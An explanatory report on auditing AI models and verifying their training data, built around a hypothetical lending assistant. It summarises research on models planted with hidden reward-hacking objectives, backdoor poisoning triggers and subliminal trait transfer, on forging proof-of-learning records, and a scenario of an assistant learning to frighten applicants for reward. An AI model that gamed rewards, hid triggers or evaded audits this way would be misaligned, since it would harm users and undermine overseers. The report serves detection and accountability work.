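The best evidence on the value of training data comes from an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which four human teams looked for a fault that researchers had planted in a model. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the model as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The motivation was a form of reward hacking, in which a model pursues high scores rather than the good answers that the scores should measure.

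Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This comparison doesn't separate the value of the data from that of the weights, and with only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the results.

Researchers can rerun automated auditors many times, which gives better evidence about each tool. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, examine its internal activity and search its training data found the objective in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The tools for examining internal activity and for searching the training data by meaning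 were both key to finding the objective.

The data search may have been more useful in this game than it would be in a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues say the game inspired one of their own methods, which plants a behavior by training a model on documents that describe it. An auditor who finds such a document has practically found the answer. The lender's chats would contain no document stating that the assistant treats a minority worse.

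A natural language autoencoder translates a model's internal activity into sentences. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, agents with this tool outperformed others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. But the sentences can be false. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a reduction in false claims, but also that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks. An auditor should use the tool's output to decide what to test, and base any conclusions on the tests.

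Researchers planted the faults in all of these experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary with how researchers plant the faults, and that success may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally. On present evidence, training data helps in an open-ended search, but an auditor with the weights can sometimes do without it.

### Comparing two versions of a model

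An auditor who has the weights from before and after a period of training can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject alters a model's internal activity even when it reads unrelated text. Their method has three steps:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 ordinary passages, mostly from the web.
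2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's internal activity from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the passages.
3. Translate this difference into the words it most resembles. Then add an enlarged copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model writes.

In one case, a model that had learned false facts about baking gave baking instructions when asked for a joke. An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 models, or 91%. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions.

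The method works much less well after broad training. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of the general training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Mixing in unrelated text also weakened the traces of narrow training, even when it amounted to only a tenth of the fine-tuning data. When there was as much unrelated text as narrow training data, the agents could reliably identify at most the general subject of the narrow training. A developer could therefore remove most of the evidence easily, perhaps without meaning to.

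The lending assistant's training was narrow, but comparing the assistant with the original pretrained model might reveal only that it had learned from loan applications. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the disparity grew would be more informative but difficult, because a day's training used only about 850 chats, while the models with false facts had each trained on 40,000 documents.

Other comparisons use only the two versions' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes running both on the same text and listing the tokens whose scores most often change sharply. In another approach, a language model describes how the two versions behave differently. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method that examines internal activity.

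An auditor who suspects a specific hidden behavior can test for it with a small amount of new training. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on blatant examples of a behavior while allowing only a small fraction of the weights to change. A model that already has the behavior should learn to show it openly sooner than one that doesn't. This method distinguished five models with hidden faults from their five clean counterparts in every pair when it changed 5% of the weights, while ten kinds of trick prompts failed to tell them apart. When too many weights could change, the clean models learned the behavior too.

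The lender's auditor could apply this test to the original model and the day-90 checkpoint. But Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so a positive result should lead to more paired tests before any accusation.

### Problems that a stored dataset can hide

Training data can look harmless even when it has changed a model's behavior. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends an experiment in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes starts to favor cats too. This transfer of a trait through apparently unrelated data is called subliminal learning.

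An auditor with the complete dataset would see only lists of numbers, but the weights could reveal more. Minder and colleagues' agent examined a model that had learned a preference for cats from such lists, and identified the preference from the model's internal traces alone.

Subliminal learning is real but fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found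 almost none in one of the models tested.

The effect extends beyond numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five animal preferences passed strongly to a student trained on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, despite heavy filtering. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar transfer through a judge model's scores during reinforcement learning. The lending assistant doesn't face this second risk because its reward comes from a simple rule about completed applications. If the lender replaced the rule with an AI judge, an auditor would need to test the judge as well.

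Harmful data can also be too rare to notice. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

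If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's dataset would contain about 155 million documents. An auditor who read a random 100,000 of them would have only about a 15% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Tests of the model's behavior would probably miss the problem too, unless the auditor happened to use the trigger.

Once someone discovers the trigger, an auditor without the dataset could still confirm that it works, but would need other records to find out where it came from. If the dataset had been kept, the auditor could search it for every document containing the trigger phrase and perhaps learn who wrote them.

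### Auditing a model that keeps changing

The lending assistant's weights change every hour, so the auditor's report has to identify the version it describes, most simply by the hash of its checkpoint file. The report should also record the assistant's instructions, the version of the document reader and the settings that control randomness, since a change to any of these could change the result. If the report omits these details, the lender could dismiss a bad result as belonging to an old version, or use a good one to defend a version that nobody tested.

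The auditor should run the tests on a frozen copy, separate from the live service. Otherwise, the lender's software might treat the invented applicants as real and train on their chats. The 1,000 pairs contain 2,000 applications, more than twice the number of chats the assistant normally learns from in a day.

A good result for one version doesn't guarantee the same for the next. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, compared four versions of a text classifier and found 16 cases in which an update had made its behavior worse, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Common updates could do this while leaving overall performance intact. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests, which makes versions comparable, and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It also proposes a simple measure of change:

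D = share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes

Suppose the auditor runs the same 2,000 applications through the checkpoints from two consecutive nights, and 90 outcomes change, so D is 4.5%. This alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, so the auditor has to look at the 90 cases. If 60 are new document requests to minority versions and 10 are dropped requests to minority versions, the request rate for that group has risen by 5 percentage points. If the other 20 are 10 new and 10 dropped requests in the comparison group, its rate hasn't changed, and the gap between the groups has grown by 5 points.

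Running the full test on every hourly version would take 48,000 invented applications a day. Testing only the nightly checkpoint is more practical, but repeated testing creates false alarms. At a 5% false-positive rate, 90 nightly tests of a fair assistant would produce four or five false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm over the 90 nights below 5%, the auditor could divide 5% by 90 and require a result that would occur by chance less than 0.06% of the time. The split of 110 to 50 would easily meet this stricter threshold.

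The auditor also has to decide how large a change deserves an investigation. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioral shift as a change larger than a threshold that depends on the measure and the setting. If the auditor compares each checkpoint only with the previous night's, a slow drift may never cross the threshold. For example, a gap that grows steadily from zero to 6 points over 90 days increases by less than 0.07 points a night. With a threshold of 2 points, the auditor would miss it in nightly comparisons but would detect it after about a month by comparing with the original version.

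## Recording training so that it can be checked without keeping the data

The lender could have deleted every chat within the hour and still kept a record that auditors could use to determine whether it had trained on a particular chat. But it would have had to make this record before deleting the chats, so only developers who plan for an audit have this option. A simple log of the data is easy to keep. Showing that the finished model was trained on the logged data is harder, and researchers have only partly solved that problem.

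### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns any file into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a one-line chat or a film. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of a chat and deletes the text can't later pass off a different text as the original. Cryptographers call such a value a commitment, because it fixes the data without revealing it.

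A Merkle tree lets a developer commit to a whole dataset with one hash. The software hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four chats:

a = hash(chat 1), b = hash(chat 2), c = hash(chat 3), d = hash(chat 4)

e = hash(a, b), f = hash(c, d)

root = hash(e, f)

Suppose an applicant has a copy of chat 3 and wants to know whether it is in the log. The lender gives her d and e. She hashes her copy to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f. If the result equals the published root, her chat is in the log, because the lender had no practical way to invent a d and an e that lead to the same root. Each time the log doubles in size, she needs only one more hash from the lender. For the 76,500 chats of the assistant's first 90 days, she would need 17 hashes, which total 544 bytes.

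To be able to prove that an item is absent, the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree. Suppose the sorted list contains hashes that begin with 12, 27, 45 and 80, and the hash of the applicant's chat begins with 33. That hash would have to sit between 27 and 45, so the lender proves it is absent by showing that those two are next to each other. This works only if the list is in order, so an auditor has to check the order of all the hashes once. The lender's hashes would take up less than 2.5 megabytes, so it could hand over the whole list instead.

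The developer then sends the root to an outsider, such as a notary or a timestamping service, which signs and dates it. After that, the developer can't add, remove or alter an item without changing the root. The lender would do this every hour before deleting the chats, and would include the previous root in each new one so that it couldn't drop an hour from the record. All 2,160 hourly roots would fit in 70 kilobytes.

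Hashes hide long texts better than short ones. Someone who suspects that a chat contained little more than a name and a loan amount can hash every plausible combination and look for a match. The lender can prevent this by mixing one secret key into every hash and giving the key to an independent auditor, who does the searches. Mixing a different random number into each chat's hash would be a mistake, because the lender could then hide a chat from an applicant by withholding its number.

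### What a log costs

Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, in 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each:

15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

15 billion hashes × 32 bytes = 480 gigabytes

The hashes take up 480 gigabytes, 1/125 of the space the text takes up. Storing the upper levels of the tree as well would roughly double the 480 gigabytes, but the developer can recompute them when necessary.

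Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the cost of 81 terabytes of storage at less than $100,000, or 0.1% of a $100 million training run. At the same price per terabyte, storing the text would cost less than about $74,000 and the hashes less than $600. Renting long-term storage at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month would cost $1,200 a month for the text, or $144,000 over ten years, and about $10 a month for the hashes, or $1,150 over ten years. These figures are for one uncompressed copy at constant prices, and video would take up far more space.

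The better reasons for discarding the training text and keeping only hashes are privacy, copyright and promises to customers. Cost is a poor excuse, because a company that can pay for a $100 million training run can also pay to store the text.

### Where a simple log falls short

Changing one character of a text changes its hash completely. A novelist whose ebook has a different copyright page from the developer's copy will find no match. Developers also clean and split texts before training, and a claimant has to process the text in exactly the same way to get a matching hash.

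In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) reduce the problem by hashing 50-character pieces of text instead of whole documents. They store the results in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero. For each piece, the software uses the hashes to choose several bits and sets them to one. To look up a piece later, it checks whether all of that piece's bits are one. The filter sometimes gives a false match, because other pieces may have set the same bits, but it never misses a piece that was added.

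The software cuts each training document into consecutive 50-character pieces, but it checks a claimant's text from every starting character. Any 99-character passage copied from the document must contain at least one complete piece. Altering one character in a 4,000-character document changes only one of its 80 pieces. Fifty characters are usually enough to identify a source. In a large sample of text, only about 1.6% of 50-character pieces also appeared elsewhere, compared with 79% of 10-character pieces.

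For the Pile, a large public collection of text, the filter takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the data's size, and falsely matches about one piece in 1,000. Several matches spaced 50 characters apart are much less likely to be a coincidence. The software reads the text as a stream, so a developer could build the filter during training and never store the text. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a code-writing model whose developers released a 26-gigabyte filter of this kind. A filter for 15 trillion tokens averaging four characters each would need about 2 terabytes.

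With either kind of log, a claimant must have the text to search for it. An applicant who kept no copy of her chat cannot do this, though the lender could fix the problem by giving every applicant the exact file it hashed. An auditor also cannot browse a list of hashes to see what sort of material the hashes came from, so the log gives the auditor no way to look for the cause of a problem when nobody yet knows what it is.

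The most serious weakness is that the developer writes the log. The developer can hash one dataset and train on another, and the timestamp will prove only that the false entry existed by a certain date. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit on tools that certify where data came from. Such a tool can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

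### Proof-of-learning and its attackers

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) connects data to weights by having a verifier repeat parts of the training. The paper is mainly concerned with stolen models and with training on other people's machines. The developer saves regular checkpoints and records which examples were used between them. The verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next, as in the test for forged records described earlier, and accepts any difference between the retrained weights and the saved checkpoint that is below a threshold set to allow for rounding errors. To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest updates, on the assumption that a fake record will contain some suspiciously large ones.

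Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as real training. Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented ways to fake one with less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain how one of these methods exploits the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the final weights are a distance of 10 from an invented starting point. The attacker places 1,000 false checkpoints along a straight line between the two, each 0.01 from the last, then looks for examples that barely move the weights. When the verifier trains on those examples, the result stays well within 0.1 of the next checkpoint and passes.

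A verifier can stop this attack by demanding more frequent checkpoints, which allow a lower threshold. But Fang and colleagues built other fakes that take less computation and work across different settings. They also found that a cheat can control which updates are largest, and so choose which ones the verifier repeats. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without better understanding how training behaves, and suggested commitments as a promising approach.

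Proof-of-learning is no help once the data is gone, since the verifier needs the examples to repeat a step.

### Letting the data choose its own order

A proof of training data is a protocol by which a developer convinces a checker which data produced a set of weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term. They wanted protection even against a cheat who is willing to spend more on computation than honest training would cost. Their main defense ties the random choices in training to the data:

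seed = hash(hash(d₁), hash(d₂), …, hash(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and r is a random number that the developer picks. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single letter in one example changes the whole order. To falsely claim that it trained on a different dataset, a developer would need that dataset's order to fit the checkpoints it has already saved, which is practically impossible. The developer also can't forge a record by swapping in batches with similar gradients, because it doesn't choose what goes into each batch.

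To check that the checkpoints follow the claimed order, the verifier relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen:

memorization of an example = average loss on unused examples − loss on that example

This number jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the example, then gradually falls. Choi and colleagues observed the pattern in GPT-2 and in models with up to a billion weights. Testing 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original run. In their GPT-2 experiments, the test could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used.

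Data the developer added in secret is harder to catch, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. An unusually large change in the weights can reveal it, and the verifier can then retrain that segment. But a modest addition to a few segments would go unnoticed, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted triggers.

Choi and colleagues say that the method doesn't apply to online or reinforcement learning, where the developer can't know the data in advance. They suggest a version for data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each batch. The lender's hourly updates are too small for this, because each update averages over all of that hour's 36 or so chats, so their order makes no difference. To use this version, the lender would have to collect a day's 850 chats, shuffle them into several updates, and save at least two checkpoints during training. If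 it then deleted the chats, an auditor could recompute the seed from the hashes, but couldn't run the memorization test or retrain a segment.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, do the expensive checks while the data still exists. Their software runs alongside training and produces a signed record called a tape. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the software records hashes of the initial weights and of the training program, along with a one-time number registered with the verifier.
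2. At each step, it records hashes of the batch, and fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state before and after the update.
3. It calculates a random number from the record so far, including the result of the step, and uses it to select about 1% of steps for checking. The developer has to commit to the result before learning whether the software will check it.
4. For a selected step, the software restores the earlier state, repeats the update on the same batch, and compares the results.
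5. It signs each record with a key that it uses only once, and includes a hash of the previous record so that nobody can remove or reorder steps.

To fingerprint the weights quickly, the software multiplies each table of weights by a narrow, fixed table of random numbers and hashes the much smaller result. Each number in that result is a sum of weights multiplied by random numbers. A change to the weights goes undetected only if its effects cancel out in all of these sums, which requires changing many weights together.

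Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. With 1% of steps checked, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. These figures come from runs on two chips, where the software could do much of its copying while the chips exchanged data. Training would probably slow down more on a setup that spends less time waiting for data exchanges.

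If the 19% held for a $100 million run, the tape would cost $19 million, more than 130 times the cost of storing the text for ten years. A developer that is free to keep its data and checkpoints could instead let an auditor repeat selected training steps later.

If a developer trains on undeclared data in k steps, and every check of such a step exposes the difference, then

chance of catching the developer = 1 − 0.99^k

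| False steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

The poisoning experiments described earlier needed 250 documents to plant a trigger. The software would have a 92% chance of catching a developer who hid one of these documents in each of 250 steps, but only a 1% chance if the developer put all 250 into one step, although the model might not learn the trigger as well that way. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning, but they spread the false data evenly over the run.

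The guarantee that can be proved is also weaker than the formula suggests. A cheat might design a change that cancels out in the fingerprint. Repeating the step would then expose the change only if it affected the one weight that is compared, which is chosen at random. If the change affects a tenth of the weights, the chance of detection falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it takes about 3,000 false steps to reach a 95% chance of detecting at least one. In experiments on a model with 100 million weights, though, the fingerprint caught deliberate attempts to evade it.

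The method depends on several assumptions:

- **The developer can't tamper with the checking software.** The fast version runs on the developer's own machine and protects itself by disguising its code. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and some of the protections are "best-effort". A version that relies on zero-knowledge proofs would remove the assumption but run more slowly.
- **The developer gets only one attempt.** The verifier must treat an abandoned run as a failure. A developer with 100 false steps escapes 37% of the time, so with unlimited attempts it would need fewer than three on average.
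- **No data is hidden in the training program or the initial weights.** The lending assistant began as a pretrained model, and a tape of its hourly updates would reveal nothing about how another company trained that model.

Once the data is gone, a verifier with the tape, the initial state and the final checkpoint can still confirm that the signatures are valid, that each step began where the last one ended, that the random rule selected the checked steps, that those steps passed, and that the final weights match the tape. But the verifier can't repeat any more steps or read a suspicious batch.

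The tape includes a short hash of every run of L tokens in a batch, where L is fixed in advance, so someone who has a text can also search the tape for it. If someone discovers a trigger phrase of at least L tokens years later, an auditor can find the steps that trained on it.

These short hashes may reveal more than the lender would like. For tokens numbered t₁ to t_L, the formula is

H = t₁a^(L−1) + t₂a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p)

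If a and p are public and the tape lists the hashes in order, anyone who has the tape could reconstruct most of the text. Multiplying one hash by a and subtracting the result from the next hash cancels everything except two unknowns, the token that dropped out and the token that came in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a computer can quickly find the pair that fits. Marone and Van Durme warn of a similar danger with overlapping pieces, so their filter stores only pieces that don't overlap. The lender should restrict access to the tape or scramble these hashes with a secret key.

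### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a checker, without revealing the secret inputs, that they did a calculation correctly. The developer writes a training step as a long list of equations, commits to the data and weights, and proves that it knows values that satisfy every equation.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. A Merkle tree commits the developer to the data, its sources and licenses, and any quotas for particular sources. The system proves every step, so a checker doesn't have to rely on a 1% sample. It merges the proofs into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which the checker can verify in less than 200 milliseconds. The developer can delete each batch after proving the step that used it.

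Producing the proofs is slow. Akgül and colleagues needed 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report two to four minutes per step for another system, on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, this meant allocating about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for a single step.

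Spending four minutes on the proof for each step would make a run of a million steps impractical, but the lender has an hour between updates. If one step covered an hour's chats, the proof would be ready well before the next update. Someone would first have to adapt the software to the lender's reinforcement learning. Most of these systems also replace the floating-point arithmetic of AI chips with a simpler kind, so the lender would have to change its training to match. Akgül and colleagues' approximations raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

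*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the model but usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could also work for the largest training runs. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make such a run about 500,000 times as expensive, and put the extra cost to the developer of their own design at 2% to 10%. Their design saves work by proving only random samples:

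1. The developer commits to its data, its initial weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results. Devices on the network separately record hashes of the messages between machines, so the developer can't invent a whole run.
3. The auditor picks a step and 4,605 random entries from one of its results. The developer repeats the step and proves that those entries are correct.

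If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling is much more powerful here than in *Training Witnesses* because the auditor draws thousands of samples from a single step. But the auditor still has to pick a step in which the developer cheated.

The system is still a plan, and its costs are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. They think the riskiest is proving backpropagation (the calculation of the gradients) at a useful scale, and say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to rethink the protocol. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. The developer also has to keep each step's data for as long as the auditor may ask about that step, because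 answering requires repeating it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, is more cautious about these proofs. Its paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favors repeating random samples of the computation in facilities with no outside connection over zero-knowledge proofs, which it treats as a fallback until they mature.

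### Secure hardware and public logs

A trusted execution environment is much faster, but the auditor has to trust the company that made the chip. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key protected by the hardware. The signature, called an attestation, shows which program ran. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, an outsider can check that the hash matches the code, then read the code to see what the program does.

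*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) introduced this combination of secure hardware and open source code for private data from phones. Google's newer system for training Gboard builds on it. InfoQ (2025) describes a related Google system that finds new words in what people type. Google records the software and the cryptographic proofs in a public log for outside auditors. The documentation for Google's published code, *confidential federated compute*, explains how to match log entries to compiled programs. The entries cover both the service that holds the keys and the policies on who may use the data.

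The log shows which programs could read the data, but not what people typed. An auditor could confirm that only a program with differential privacy had access, but couldn't find out whether a particular person's message was among the uploads. A developer could make this possible to check by having the program build a Merkle tree of its inputs and sign the root together with the trained weights. The signature would link the data to the model without anyone else having to repeat any of the training.

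All of these guarantees depend on the chips. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says that outsiders could discover any subversion of the system's privacy, as long as the secure hardware from AMD, Intel and others works correctly. Someone who broke into that hardware might be able to read the data or sign a false attestation.

### A log for the lending assistant

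The lender's training run is so small that combining several of these methods would take few resources. At the end of each chat, the lender would give the applicant a file with the exact text. Every hour, it would build one sorted Merkle tree of all the chats it received and another of the chats it trained on, and have an outsider timestamp both roots. It would then delete the text. It could also keep a compressed gradient and a few facts about each chat, to help trace a behavior later.

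Checking 1% of the updates would not be enough. Over 90 days, the software would repeat only about 22 of 2,160. If a faulty filter let refused chats into training for one day, that would affect at most 24 updates, and the chance of catching it would be 21%. But the lender makes only one update an hour, so it can practically repeat every one. It should do this in secure hardware or on an auditor's machine, so that the lender isn't checking itself.

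An applicant who had refused to let her chat be used for training could then give her file to the auditor. The auditor would find its hash in the list of chats received. If the lender had kept its promise, the hash would be missing from the sorted training list, and the auditor could confirm this by finding two adjacent hashes that hers would fall between. The repeated updates would show that nothing outside the training list had changed the weights. She would get a nearly certain answer instead of the probability that a membership test could offer.

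To explain why the assistant asked her for extra documents, the auditor would need the compressed gradients and the facts kept with them, because the hashes wouldn't show the reason.

### What each method proves, costs, reveals and needs

| Method | What it proves | Cost | What it reveals | What the developer must store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle log | Whether an exact text is in the developer's list | 32 bytes per document | Texts that someone already has or can guess | Hashes and dated roots |
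| Marone and Van Durme's filter | That a long passage is probably in the list, or certainly isn't | About 3% of the size of the data | Passages that someone already has or can guess | The filter |
| Proof-of-learning | Little against a determined cheat | Frequent checkpoints, and repeating some steps | Data and weights, to the verifier | Data and checkpoints |
| Choi and colleagues' tests | That the claimed data produced the weights, apart from small additions | About 1.3% more computation, plus any retraining | Data, weights and code, to the verifier | Data, checkpoints and random seed |
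| Training Witnesses | That the recorded batches produced the weights, unless a few false steps escaped the checks | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Possibly most of the text, if the short hashes are public | Tape, initial state and final checkpoint |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | That every step followed the declared procedure on the committed data | About 17 seconds to 4 minutes per step | Usually the training procedure | Commitments and a small proof |
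| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal | That randomly chosen steps followed the committed procedure | An estimated 2% to 10% of the training budget | The number of layers and the model's rough size | Data and weights, until the auditor's challenges end |
| Secure hardware with a public log | Which programs could use the data | Little extra time | The programs and access policies | Attestations and log entries |

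## Holding a developer responsible without the data

Few developers keep a log that could prove what they trained on. A person harmed by a model can still sue, because many legal claims depend on what the model did or what its seller promised. Other claims, especially in copyright, depend on the training data, and some European lawmakers want developers to bear more of the burden of proving what it contained.

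### Claims about what the model did

In a product case, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm. Megan Garcia brought such a case in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot on Character Technologies' app, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design caused the death. Garcia could have argued the design claims using the app and her son's chats, without the training data.

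Claims of discriminatory effect depend on outcomes. In American law, the claimant identifies a practice and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group, but doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The company can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business need, and the claimant can then propose a less discriminatory way to meet it.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that its underwriting model used the loan default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. The settlement meant she didn't have to prove this in court. A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so American applicants now depend more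 on state officials and private lawsuits.

To prove deception, the US Federal Trade Commission has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In April 2025, the agency accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. The resulting order requires Workado to keep the evidence behind any such claim. Missing records hurt the developer in such cases, because a company needs evidence for any measurable fact it advertises.

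The applicant in the lending example could use the paired applications described earlier, in which the assistant asked for extra documents more often when the name suggested the minority group. The lender's loan files could show the effect on real applicants. The lender might answer that it has to verify identities. The applicant could reply that a document reader that works equally well on every group's papers would verify them with less harm.

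An EU directive from 2000 already shifts the burden of proof in racial discrimination cases, including those over services such as loans. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove there was none. The paired tests could be enough to shift the burden, and a lender that had deleted its chats would then lack evidence it might need for its defense.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant. It held that she had no right to see the company's records, but that the company's refusal to provide any information could count against it in court.

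### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products that reach the market or go into use after December 8, 2026. It expressly covers software, and a company that develops software for its own use counts as the manufacturer. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

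A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It can't use this defense if the defect is due to software that it still controls, so the lender couldn't escape liability by arguing that the original assistant was safe and an hourly update made it defective.

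The directive wouldn't help an applicant whose only loss was being denied a loan. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally.

But suppose the assistant learns to frighten hesitant applicants into completing their applications, because completed applications earn it a reward. One applicant develops an anxiety disorder, which a doctor diagnoses. She could sue under the directive if she can show that the assistant was defective and that its messages caused her illness.

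Article 9 would help her get evidence. If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the lender to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the lender to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

Article 10 contains several rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that the law treats as true unless the other side proves otherwise. The court must presume a defect if:

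- the lender fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires;
- the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm.

Once the applicant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her illness if the illness is typical of such a defect.

Article 10 also requires a court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but, despite disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them. The directive's main example of such difficulties is technical complexity.

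### Evidence that the developer never kept

Article 9 almost certainly doesn't cover chats that the lender discarded before the case. It requires the lender to disclose evidence at its disposal, but not to create or save any. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes this duty as covering evidence in the defendant's possession. "Disposal" may be somewhat wider, and could include copies that a cloud provider would return on request, but it can't sensibly include chats that no longer exist anywhere.

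The presumption for failing to disclose has the same limit, because it applies only to evidence that Article 9 requires the lender to hand over. A lender would trigger it by deleting chats after a court ordered their disclosure, but not by having always discarded chats within the hour. Article 9 also applies only once someone is claiming compensation in court, whereas the American duty to preserve evidence can begin as soon as a company should expect a lawsuit. National law would have to deal with anything the lender deleted between those two points.

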